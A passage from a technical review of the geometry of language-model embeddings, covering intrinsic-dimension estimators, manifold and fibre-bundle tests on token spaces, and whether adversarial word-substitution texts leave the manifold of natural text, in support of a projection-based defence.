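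Greater length alone is not enough. If a layer simply doubled every vector, the distances in the example would become 20 and 21.4, and the estimate would still be 10. The expansion must therefore be uneven across directions. Schulte and Rügamer looked for this unevenness in the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions of the whole cloud. They divided each variance by the total to get shares $p_i$ and computed the entropy

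$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, the entropy is $S = \log k$. The entropy rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the GRIDE estimates did. The paper reports the same resemblance in several image models and suggests that the estimates really reflect how widely the variance is spread over straight directions.

The match is between the shapes of two curves, and the two quantities can diverge. The closed curve with a participation ratio of 768, for example, also has the highest possible entropy, though its intrinsic dimension is 1. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) found a divergence in a trained network too. As an image model called DINO trained, an entropy-based count of its linear directions rose while its estimated intrinsic dimension fell. They used an estimator based on the shortest network of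 links that joins all the points, so their result does not show how TwoNN or GRIDE would have behaved.

Mordacq and colleagues also found that neighbour ratios can mislead when points are evenly spaced. They placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which is one-dimensional. As they added points, their own estimator approached 1, but TwoNN's estimate grew without limit. Each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, one on each side, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is close to zero, which makes the estimate large. The TwoNN formula assumes random sampling, under which such near-ties are rare. A layer could therefore raise the estimate just by spacing its vectors more evenly, without adding any direction of variation.

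### Tests on data of known dimension

Artificial data let researchers compare an estimate with the right answer, and the errors go both ways.

The estimates are too low in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 random points from solid balls of increasing dimension. TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimated the true dimension, by more as it grew, and changing the number of neighbours did not fix this. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) also reports that the maximum-likelihood estimate was substantially too low for 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud.

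Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that this happens because neighbours in high dimensions are not close together. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball, a smaller ball at its centre needs one ten-thousandth of the volume to contain one point on average. The smaller ball's radius is 5% of the large ball's in three dimensions, 63% in 20 dimensions and 91% in 100. The formulas assume constant density within the smaller ball, but in high dimensions a ball of that size around most points would extend beyond the edge of the data.

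An estimator called DANCo corrects for this by comparing the data with simulated samples of every candidate dimension. Huang and colleagues tested ten estimators on 24 artificial manifolds, and DANCo had the lowest average error, at 6%, compared with 11% for TwoNN and 19% for maximum likelihood. However, DANCo also relies on the angles between neighbours, which depend on the lengths of the vectors. It estimated about 72 dimensions for a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud, but about 23 after Huang and colleagues multiplied each point by a random factor, which leaves the true dimension unchanged. Raw network activations also vary in length, so DANCo's lower error on artificial manifolds may not carry over to embeddings.

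Noise has the opposite effect. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of dimension 1 to 8, placed in a 32-dimensional space with noise of 0.05. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and the estimate for the one-dimensional sphere, a circle, was 18.7. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates displaces a point by about 0.28, while 500 points on a circle of radius 1 are only about 0.013 apart, so the distances between nearest neighbours depend almost entirely on the noise. Adly had planned to measure the dimension of a trained network's activations and, after this test, drew no conclusions from those measurements.

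An estimate of about 19 for a noisy circle is close to the values reported for language models. This doesn't mean that those values come from noise. Cheng and colleagues, for example, sampled 10,000 vectors at a time and usually compared the 32nd and 64th neighbours, which are less sensitive to noise. But we can't tell a noisy curve from a clean 20-dimensional surface by the estimate alone.

More data would not settle the matter, because sample size itself changes the answer. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, derived how TwoNN's estimate depends on the number of points $N$ when the data lie near a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold:

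$$\hat d(N) \approx d + C N^{-2/d} + B N^{2/d}$$

The term with $C$ comes from curvature and uneven density, and the term with $B$ comes from noise. As the points become denser, the $C$ term shrinks and the $B$ term grows. The estimate is close to the true dimension only in a middle range of densities where both terms are small, if such a range exists.

Capelli tested the formula on simulations of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. The distances between its ten heavy atoms have exactly 24 independent directions of variation. TwoNN gave 7.6 with 100 configurations and 15.6 with 200,000, and the estimates had still not levelled off. At $d = 24$ the leading error shrinks like $N^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. Fitting the formula to the whole series and extrapolating gave between 23.5 and 25.3, close to the true value, but the extrapolation relies on the molecule's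 shape varying smoothly. Discrete texts have no comparable limit to extrapolate to. Because the estimates change with sample size, one from 1,800 embeddings is not directly comparable with one from 10,000.

Linear measures have problems of their own. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is too low in small samples. When every coordinate of the vectors is available, their approximate rule for $P$ inputs becomes

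$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

With 100 texts and a true dimension of 100, the measured dimension would be about 50. Chun and colleagues compared the usual calculation with a corrected one on a Llama 3 model, using about a tenth of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The uncorrected values were far too low, but they rose and fell across the layers much as the corrected ones did. So a biased measure can still be useful for comparing layers if the bias is similar in all of them.

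Other linear counts depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Column-permutation parallel analysis shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, then decides how many principal directions to keep by comparing their variances in the original data with those in the shuffled copy. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the internal coordinates of language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stayed the same. This left the variances along the principal directions unchanged but altered the shuffled copy. In a controlled comparison, the number of directions kept changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Most changes were small. In the full set of experiments, the median change was 2 and a typical count was 39. Rotations preserve all distances and principal variances, so they do not affect TwoNN, maximum likelihood,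 GRIDE or the participation ratio.

### Dimension at the scale of an attack

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that replacing a word moves an embedding by a finite distance, so a defender needs to know how natural embeddings are arranged at about that distance, not in the limit $r \to 0$. Capelli similarly describes TwoNN's value as "a property of the data at the scale probed by its N".

The dimension at a finite scale can rise from one layer to the next without contradicting the lemma. A ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide is two-dimensional, but points a few centimetres apart on it appear to lie on a line. A layer that widens the ribbon a thousandfold is Lipschitz with $L = 1000$ and leaves the true dimension at 2. But an estimate based on neighbours a few centimetres apart rises from 1 to 2, and both values are correct at that scale. The middle-layer peak could arise in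 the same way if the early layers magnify small differences in meaning until they are as large as the distances between neighbours. This would also explain why the entropy rises at the same time.

The reply also preserves the rough size of the estimates, which matters most for projection. With 100 configurations, TwoNN's estimate for Capelli's molecule was too low by a factor of three. If an estimate of 20 were too low by the same factor, the true dimension would be 60, and a random displacement would keep about 28% of its length after projection instead of about 16%, so projection would still remove most of it. Losing directions too thin to show up in the estimate also does little harm, because flattening the original ribbon onto its centre line moves each point by at most half a millimetre.

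Comparisons between layers are harder to justify. Neighbour distances grow with depth, so an estimate based on the 32nd and 64th neighbours uses a larger radius in layer 15 than in layer 5. The displacement caused by a word substitution may also grow, but not necessarily at the same rate. To choose the layer where projection would work best, a defender would have to measure that displacement in each layer and estimate the dimension at a matching radius.

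The available data may be too sparse to measure the dimension at that radius. Suppose a substitution moves a review's embedding by 2 units, while the nearest other review is 10 units away. Every neighbour-based estimate then describes structure at a scale at least five times larger than the attack. Collecting more reviews hardly helps, because with $N$ reviews in $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. In 20 dimensions, halving that distance takes about a million times as many reviews.

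A low dimension at a finite scale also doesn't imply a curved surface. A Gaussian cloud with a large variance in a few directions and progressively smaller variances in the rest can produce a low estimate too, because directions much thinner than the distances between neighbours have little effect on the estimators. If embeddings are like that, as the match with entropy suggests they might be, a defender could project them onto a flat subspace found by principal component analysis and would gain little by learning a curved manifold. Testing both projections against the same attacks could decide between them.

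## Do embeddings form one smooth manifold, many separate pieces or something rougher?

A dimension estimate doesn't determine the shape of the data. Embeddings with an estimated dimension of 20 could form one smooth surface, thousands of separate clumps, or a surface with sharp points and places where several sheets meet. If the embeddings form separate pieces, a displaced embedding may end up closer to the wrong piece and be projected onto it. If two sheets meet at a point, the reach is zero, so even a tiny displacement near that point can leave an embedding with more than one nearest point to project onto.

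Researchers have found evidence for all three possibilities, but they studied different kinds of vectors, so the findings do not directly contradict each other.

### Separate pieces

The most direct test of this idea uses images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, start with the example of handwritten digits. We can probably deform any 2 gradually into any other 2 while keeping it a 2 throughout, but deforming a 2 into an 8 would take us through shapes that are neither. The 2s and the 8s should therefore form separate pieces. The pieces should also differ in dimension, since an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1.

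Brown and colleagues tested this with image generators. A typical generator is a continuous function that turns random noise into images. They proved that such a function cannot turn noise from one connected region into separate pieces, so it must produce some images in the gaps between them. If the classes are separate, a set of generators, one per class, should beat a single generator that uses the same amount of computation.

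Brown and colleagues found that training a separate image generator for each class usually worked better than training a single generator on all the classes. They scored the generated images by their statistical difference from real ones, so a lower score is better. Separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on handwritten digits, from 51.2 to 36.8 on pictures of clothing, and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Extra parameters do not explain the gain, because splitting the same images into random groups gave worse scores than a single generator. On photographs of house numbers, though, a random split did about as well as a split by class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, separate generators did much worse than a single one (209.9 against 145.0). Brown and colleagues suspect that each class had too few images.

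They also estimated the dimension of each class separately, and the estimates varied widely in every collection except the house numbers. These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison of generators, because they rely on the maximum-likelihood estimator, which Schulte and Rügamer object to. Their objections don't apply to the comparison, because it doesn't use neighbour distances.

For text, the evidence is mostly of clusters, such as those in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*. These clusters may explain why contextual embeddings lie in a narrow cone. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) defines vectors as isotropic if they spread evenly in all directions. Suppose one tight cluster is centred at (10, 1) and another at (10, −1). Every vector then points roughly the same way, and the cosine similarity between the centres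 is 0.98. But if we subtract each cluster's centre from its members, the resulting vectors can point in any direction. Embeddings can therefore lie in a narrow cone even if each cluster is isotropic around its own centre. Clusters don't show that the embeddings form disconnected pieces, because a thin bridge of rarer texts may join two dense clusters.

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) uses "manifold" to mean the cloud of contextual embeddings that share a label, such as all occurrences of one word or all proper nouns. The study assigns each cloud at random to one of two sides and measures how many clouds a flat boundary can still sort correctly, relative to the number of coordinates. When a word was masked and BERT predicted it from context, the clouds became easier to separate from layer to layer. The clouds of individual unmasked words were easiest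 to separate at the input and became harder to separate as the vectors took in context. A deployed classifier receives unmasked words, so its word clouds should not become more distinct in deeper layers.

Being separable by a flat boundary is also different from being disconnected. A line can separate the two halves of a disc even though they touch. A small disc inside a larger ring is disconnected from the ring, but no line separates them.

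Film reviews may not form one piece per label either. Someone could turn an enthusiastic review into a hostile one sentence by sentence, and every version along the way would be a legitimate review, whereas the shapes between a 2 and an 8 are not all valid digits. Training a classifier on the two labels may still push their embeddings apart. Repeating Brown and colleagues' comparison with text embeddings instead of images would be a good way to find out. Either way, TMD uses a generator that can produce separate pieces.

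### Smooth curves for single features

Other researchers have found smooth curves inside language models by studying one concept at a time. They usually assume that an embedding is a sum of contributions from the text's features, such as being in Arabic or mentioning the Eiffel Tower, each with its own direction. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, extend this to features with many possible values. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999 or the days of the year arranged in a circle. Their first hypothesis is that the direction changes continuously with the value and that no two values share a direction. If so, the directions for the days of the year form a closed loop, and those for the years form a curve with two ends.

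They looked for these shapes in three examples. Two used an OpenAI embedding model whose vectors have 3,072 coordinates. The embeddings of colour names formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, and those of the 365 dates of the year formed another. For the third example, they took vectors from the seventh layer of GPT-2 and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a vector into features, to extract the part that represents the year. The years lay along a winding curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

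A second hypothesis concerns distances. Suppose that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, a distance $d$ apart, the cosine similarity of their unit vectors $u$ and $v$ is a smooth decreasing function $g(d^2)$. Identical values have a similarity of 1, so $g(0) = 1$. For unit vectors, $|u - v|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, and for small $d$ this gives

$$|u - v| \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$$

Each short step along the curve is then proportional to the step between the values, so the lengths of whole paths, which are sums of these steps, are proportional too. The curve can bend through many dimensions and still preserve distances measured along it.

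The dates passed this test, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the curve and distance in the calendar. The colours gave weaker support. The years failed on an ordinary scale, but the correlation was 0.99 when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. On that scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model could plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but Modell and colleagues chose the new scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also had to reduce the OpenAI embeddings to a few dimensions first, and they note that the discarded dimensions often contain structure too.

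Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a model uses such a curve. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. They averaged the second-layer vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and the averages formed a single twisting curve within those six dimensions.

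They then edited the vectors at the end of a 42-character line, subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they confined the edit to the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The curve describes averages, though, and individual vectors scatter around it, so classifiers that estimated the count from single vectors were typically off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, so unusual text can disrupt the model's count even though the model represents it on a smooth curve.

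These results concern single features, whereas the embedding of a film review combines many. If two features vary independently, each along its own curve, their sum covers a two-dimensional surface, and twenty such features would cover a twenty-dimensional one. But most features are absent from most texts. Reviews that mention a year, for example, can vary in a way that other reviews cannot, so the embeddings would form pieces of different dimensions that meet where a feature's strength fades to zero. The combined set can therefore fail to be a manifold even if each feature is smooth. *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* calls a space made of such pieces a *stratified manifold*.

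*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* makes a much stronger claim, that all the contextual embeddings in a layer lie on one smooth, connected manifold. It supports this with low estimates of dimension and measurements of curvature. The low estimates don't show that there is a single manifold, because separate or touching pieces can also have a low dimension. Like any manifold hypothesis, the claim is also informative only if it includes a limit on how sharply the manifold can bend.

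### How to test for roughness

Robinson and colleagues test the manifold hypothesis directly, for the token input embeddings of four models. Around each token they draw a ball of radius $r$ and count the tokens inside. As with the pointwise dimension, the count on a $d$-dimensional manifold with roughly even density grows like $r^d$, so

$$\log(\text{count}) \approx d \log r + \text{constant}$$

A plot of log-count against log-radius is then a straight line with slope $d$. This holds only at radii smaller than the manifold's reach, because in a larger ball the surface may bend noticeably or another part of it may enter. Strictly speaking, a finite vocabulary has dimension zero, so the slope describes the token's surroundings at a finite scale.

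Smooth data can also produce a bend in the line. A narrow ribbon, for example, has a slope of 2 at small radii and 1 at radii larger than its width, where it looks one-dimensional. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a more permissive hypothesis, that the data form a *fibre bundle*. Here this means a space with a large-scale part, like the ribbon's length, and a copy of the same small-scale part, like its width, attached at every point. The small-scale part could be noise, as long as it has the same number of dimensions everywhere.

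In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. A small ball already extends in every direction the data have, and a larger ball can only reach the edge of the data in some of them. A rise means that new directions appear farther out. For example, if a needle stands on a table, small balls around a point one centimetre up the needle contain only needle, so the slope is 1. Once the radius exceeds one centimetre, the ball includes part of the table and the slope increases.

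Robinson and colleagues look for one change of slope at a smaller radius and another at a larger radius around each token, and run three tests:

- The manifold test rejects if the slope changes significantly in either direction.
- The first fibre-bundle test rejects if the slope rises significantly at the smaller radius.
- The second fibre-bundle test rejects if the slope rises significantly at the larger radius.

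They illustrate the method with three symbols in GPT-2's vocabulary. The plot for "#" is consistent with a single line of slope 53. The line for "¢" bends at a distance of about 3.9. The line for "$" bends at 3.8 and again at 4.0, and the outer bend is a kind that a fibre bundle rules out. None of the three is significant at the p-value threshold of 0.001 that they use for their results.

A rejection may mean that the token sits at a *singularity*, a point where the space does not look like flat space at any scale. It may instead mean that the space is smooth but bends more tightly than the test assumes. Robinson and colleagues chose the largest radius for each model by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that the true reach may be smaller. Uneven density could also cause a rise, because the count around a token at the edge of a dense cluster grows faster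 than $r^d$ as the ball expands into the cluster, even if there is no singularity.

### One token in a thousand

The tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at a few dozen tokens in each of the four models. One of these models, Llemma-7B, is designed for mathematics.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Rejections expected by chance at 0.001 | Fibre-bundle rejections (smaller / larger radius) | Median slope (smaller / larger radius) |
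|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The rejection rate is about one in a thousand in every model, which is also the rate at which a test with a threshold of 0.001 rejects regular tokens by chance. Robinson and colleagues say the smallest p-value in each test accounts for multiple testing. Chance could explain most of the rejections unless the same correction applies to every token they list, in which case it explains almost none.

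Some irregularities remain even on the less favourable reading. Seven of the listed tokens are still significant under a strict correction, which divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tokens in the model. Two are in GPT-2, three in Llemma, and one each in Mistral and Pythia. They include "chemist" in GPT-2 and "psychotic" in Pythia. Each model therefore has at least one token whose surroundings do not fit a manifold with the assumed reach, but the number of such tokens is uncertain. The test does not show that the remaining tokens have smooth surroundings, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it.

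Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, yet their lists of irregular tokens are quite different. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training shapes each model's token space in a distinctive way. But two random lists would also have almost nothing in common, so the difference alone does not establish their conclusion.

### The argument from varying dimension

Robinson and colleagues also argue, without relying on these rejections, that none of the four token spaces is a single manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the slopes vary widely from token to token. At the smaller radius in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a slope of 20 or less and another quarter have a slope of 531 or more.

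However, steep slopes are not reliable estimates of dimension. In Llemma, all three quartiles are 4,096, which is the number of coordinates. A sample of 32,016 points cannot reveal 4,096 directions of variation, because doubling the radius of a ball in that many dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^{4096}$. More likely, most tokens are almost equally far from their neighbours, so the count jumps from one to thousands within a very narrow range of radii and the line is nearly vertical. At the larger radius, Llemma's quartiles are only 8, 11 and 14. The estimates still vary there, and Pythia's quartiles are 2, 5 and 145.

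If the variation is real, it rules out a single manifold but not a union of manifolds with different dimensions, as Brown and colleagues propose for images and Nguyen and Luu assume for text. The rejections at individual tokens are a more serious problem for the union, because separate smooth pieces with a large reach should not produce them.

### Words with several meanings

Words with several meanings are one possible source of singularities. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, use the example of "mole", which can mean a birthmark or a spy. The vector for "mole" should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but these should be far from each other. They imagine a smooth space of meanings in which every sense has its own point. A model with one vector per word has to glue all the senses of "mole" to a single point. The result is a *pinched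 manifold*, in which several sheets meet at the vector for "mole". No neighbourhood of that vector looks like flat space, even if the space of meanings is smooth.

If this is right, removing the vector for "mole" from its neighbourhood should separate the sheets into as many pieces as the word has senses. To measure this, Jakubowski and colleagues take a word's nearest neighbours, record only the direction from the word to each one, and gradually merge the directions into groups. The score is high if the groups stay separate for a long time. In word vectors trained on a corpus of 65 million words, the score correlated well with a word's number of meanings. A simple method based on the same idea also performed nearly as well as the best entry in a 2010 competition for sorting the uses of ambiguous words by meaning.

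Robinson and colleagues see the same pattern in their results. The 23 fibre-bundle rejections in the four models include "affect", "monitor" and "wins", each of which can be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder", from "launder". But the list also contains "Thankfully" and "laughable", and many ordinary English words can be both nouns and verbs. To support the explanation, they would need to show that words with several meanings are more common among the rejected tokens than among the rest.

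### Does context remove the singularities?

All these tests concern vectors without context, whereas TMD corrects text embeddings. Context gives the different senses of "mole" different vectors, which may separate the sheets, so Jakubowski and colleagues expect weaker pinching in contextual embeddings. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* offers some support for this. For words that can serve as at least three parts of speech, the clouds for different parts of speech became easier to separate through BERT's layers, especially in the middle ones, but for a random sample of words they became harder to separate.

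Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot, in general, remove singularities. Let $T$ be the space of tokens and $T^w$ the space of sequences of $w$ tokens. Their argument uses the lemma that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, then $Y is a manifold too. So if $T$ is not a manifold, $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ cannot both be manifolds, and at least one of any two consecutive sequence lengths has singularities. The lemma is false for some spaces, since in the 1950s the topologist R. H. Bing constructed a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is. The conclusion still holds for simple pinches, such as several sheets glued together at a point.

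This concerns the sequences that enter the model. A second theorem gives conditions under which their singularities reach the output. Suppose that the token space fits inside a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, that the vectors have $\ell$ coordinates, and that we collect $m$ output tokens from a model with a context window of $w$ tokens. The conditions are

$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \quad \text{and} \quad m \le w$$

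The first condition is equivalent to $m\ell > 2wd$, so the outputs must have more than twice as many total coordinates as the inputs have dimensions. With that many coordinates, a typical continuous function sends different inputs to different outputs. Under these conditions, a generic transformer reproduces the shape of $T^w$ in its output, including every singularity.

Robinson and colleagues checked the conditions with the median slopes in the table above. At the smaller radius, Mistral and Pythia meet them, given at least 97 and 217 output tokens respectively. GPT-2 narrowly fails because it would need 1,038 output tokens and its context window holds only 1,024. Llemma also fails, since it would need 8,193 and its window holds 4,096. With the lower slopes from the larger radius, all four models meet the conditions with 38 output tokens or fewer. A median is too low a value for $d$, since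 the surrounding manifold has to contain every token, but Mistral and Pythia would still meet the conditions with their upper quartiles of 220 and 235.

"Generic" here means that the result holds for almost all possible transformers, but a particular trained transformer could be an exception. The theorem also does not establish how large the effect on the output would be. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers than equivalent prompts without them, but they leave testing this to future work.

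The theorem hardly applies to text classifiers. If we treat BERT-base's text embedding as a single output, with $m = 1$, the first condition becomes $768 > 2wd$. With $d = 14$, GPT-2's median slope at the larger radius, this holds only for texts of up to 27 tokens, far shorter than the average IMDB review. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the singularities might still carry over to BERT's embeddings of longer texts. To find out, someone would have to run the slope tests on the embeddings of a large collection of reviews.

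## Do adversarial texts move away from the manifold of natural text?

Projecting an embedding onto the manifold can help only if the attack has moved the embedding off the manifold. According to the *off-manifold conjecture*, adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold of natural data. It comes from research on images, where the evidence for it is strong but there are exceptions. For text, the evidence is one direct test and several indirect ones.

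### A boundary tilted towards the data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) tried to explain why a classifier can separate two classes of images almost perfectly, yet a tiny change to nearly any image can move it to the other class. They proposed that the images lie on a thin submanifold, and that training only requires the decision boundary to cut that submanifold in the right place. Away from the submanifold, the boundary can run in any direction, including almost parallel to the data and very close to them.

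They worked this out for linear classifiers. Suppose the centres of two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the data vary only along the first axis. A boundary through the origin and perpendicular to that axis is 1 unit from each centre. If we tilt the boundary by 81° about the origin, it still classifies every data point as before, but it is now only cos 81°, or about 0.16, from each centre. An attacker can change the label of (1, 0) by moving it slightly more than 0.16, almost entirely along the second axis. Projecting the result back onto the first axis gives about (0.98, 0), which the classifier labels correctly.

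Real data vary a little in every direction, but this hardly affects the argument. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data whose variance along the second axis is a millionth of that along the first. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so test accuracy hardly reveals the tilt. In their experiments, overfitting caused the strong tilts.

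### Errors on the manifold itself

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the conjecture on data whose manifold was known exactly. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a neural network had to tell which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones.

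The attack on the network stayed on the manifold. It moved a point in small steps that increased the network's error and returned the point to its sphere after each step. On the inner sphere, it found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, although no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25 to each other. Because the misclassified points were already on the manifold, projecting them onto it could not have corrected any of these errors.

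Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these data. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The spheres have 499 dimensions, far more than the estimates for text, and this matters a great deal. BERT misclassifies about 8% of unaltered IMDB reviews. At that error rate, the limit is 0.06 for $n = 500$ but 0.31 for a 20-dimensional sphere, where $n = 21$. A low-dimensional manifold therefore allows its errors to be farther from ordinary points, though it doesn't guarantee this. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors on the spheres when $n$ was below 100.

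Errors on the manifold are also avoidable in principle. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018), an idealised model that captures the symmetries of the data, such as the rotational symmetry of the spheres, can have adversarial examples only where data are rare. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, well suited to the task, that classified both spheres perfectly when it had unlimited data.

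Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared the two kinds of adversarial example on images. They made pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating and stretching them, so they knew the manifold. An ordinary attack, which could change any pixel, moved the images almost perpendicularly to the manifold, and the closest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. However, their search for that point fixed the letter and font at their true values, which a defender would not know. They found a similar result for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

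Stutz and colleagues looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by altering the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. They trained a separate generator for each class so that the altered image would keep its true label. The method worked, but such examples were much harder to find and involved recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. They concluded that these examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a model makes on new, unaltered images. The textual equivalent would be the 8% of IMDB reviews that BERT gets wrong without any attack. An attacker who can make a review resemble one of those doesn't need to leave the manifold.

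### Why attacks on images usually leave

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) extended the geometric explanation to neural networks. In this model, training first moves the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore perpendicular to the manifold.

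One study of images approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples shown, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the part along the manifold had little effect. An attack confined to the manifold needed much larger changes, and these were visually meaningful. For example, it coloured a plane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird.

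The dimpled manifold model also implies that projection would undo less of an attack when combined with adversarial training. In the model, training a classifier on adversarial examples deepens the dimples, which makes the perpendicular route to the decision boundary longer, so the best attack then runs partly along the manifold.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space away from natural images a classifier assigns to each class in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. For a standard classifier of images with 3,072 coordinates, the resulting inputs had a participation ratio, which reflects how widely they spread, of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. This ratio differs from the dimension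 of the set of such inputs, which is always 3,072 because a small enough change to a confidently labelled input leaves it confidently labelled. Across 18 networks, those with lower ratios tended to be more robust.

*GeoDetect* (2026) also provides evidence from embeddings rather than pixels. In models that embed images and text in a shared space, the embeddings of adversarial images had more of their squared length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use.

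All these attackers could move an image in almost any direction, but an attacker who substitutes words can move a text's embedding only to the points that the available replacements produce. The results for images therefore don't show whether adversarial texts also leave the manifold.

### The main test on text

Nguyen and Luu tested this with film reviews from IMDB and three language models: BERT and two other transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fine-tuned each model to classify the reviews, then trained a generator to imitate the text embeddings of natural reviews. The generator's possible outputs serve as the learned manifold. For an embedding $t$, they searched for a close output $\hat t$ and defined the distance to the manifold as

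$$d_G(t) = |t - \hat t|$$

The search tries only a limited number of outputs, so it can overestimate the distance to the learned manifold but cannot underestimate it.

The experiment compared three versions of reviews from the test set: the original, one altered by BERT-Attack, and one with random words replaced by synonyms. The random version had the same share of words replaced as BERT-Attack replaced on average. If replacing any words were enough to push a review off the manifold, the random version would be off it too.

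In all three models, the original and randomly altered reviews had nearly the same distribution of distances, while the adversarial reviews had clearly larger distances. The generator was not trained on the test reviews, so the small distances for the originals could not be due to memorisation.

This is the most direct evidence that the conjecture holds for text, but it consists of a plot for one dataset and one attack. Nguyen and Luu do not quantify how much the distributions overlap. They also tested their defence on news articles and Yelp reviews and against two other attacks, but they did not include these in the distance test.

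The distances also depend on the generator. When Nguyen and Luu switched to one that cannot produce a manifold in separate pieces, the reconstruction loss, which they define much like $d_G$, rose from 3.1 to 3.7 for BERT, from 17.7 to 19.6 for RoBERTa and from 4.7 to 7.1 for XLNet. Even the better generator can only produce coordinates between −1 and 1, so an embedding with larger coordinates would be some distance away even if the text were natural. A small distance also doesn't prove that an embedding is near the true manifold. Searching more of the generator's outputs found closer matches but slightly weakened the defence, and Nguyen and Luu suspect that some of these matches are not on the true manifold.

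### Off the manifold, or just near the boundary?

A more serious problem is that the adversarial and random versions differ in more than how their words were chosen. BERT-Attack keeps changing a review until the classifier's label changes, whereas the random versions were kept whether or not they changed the label. The adversarial reviews may therefore be far from the learned manifold partly because they are close to the decision boundary.

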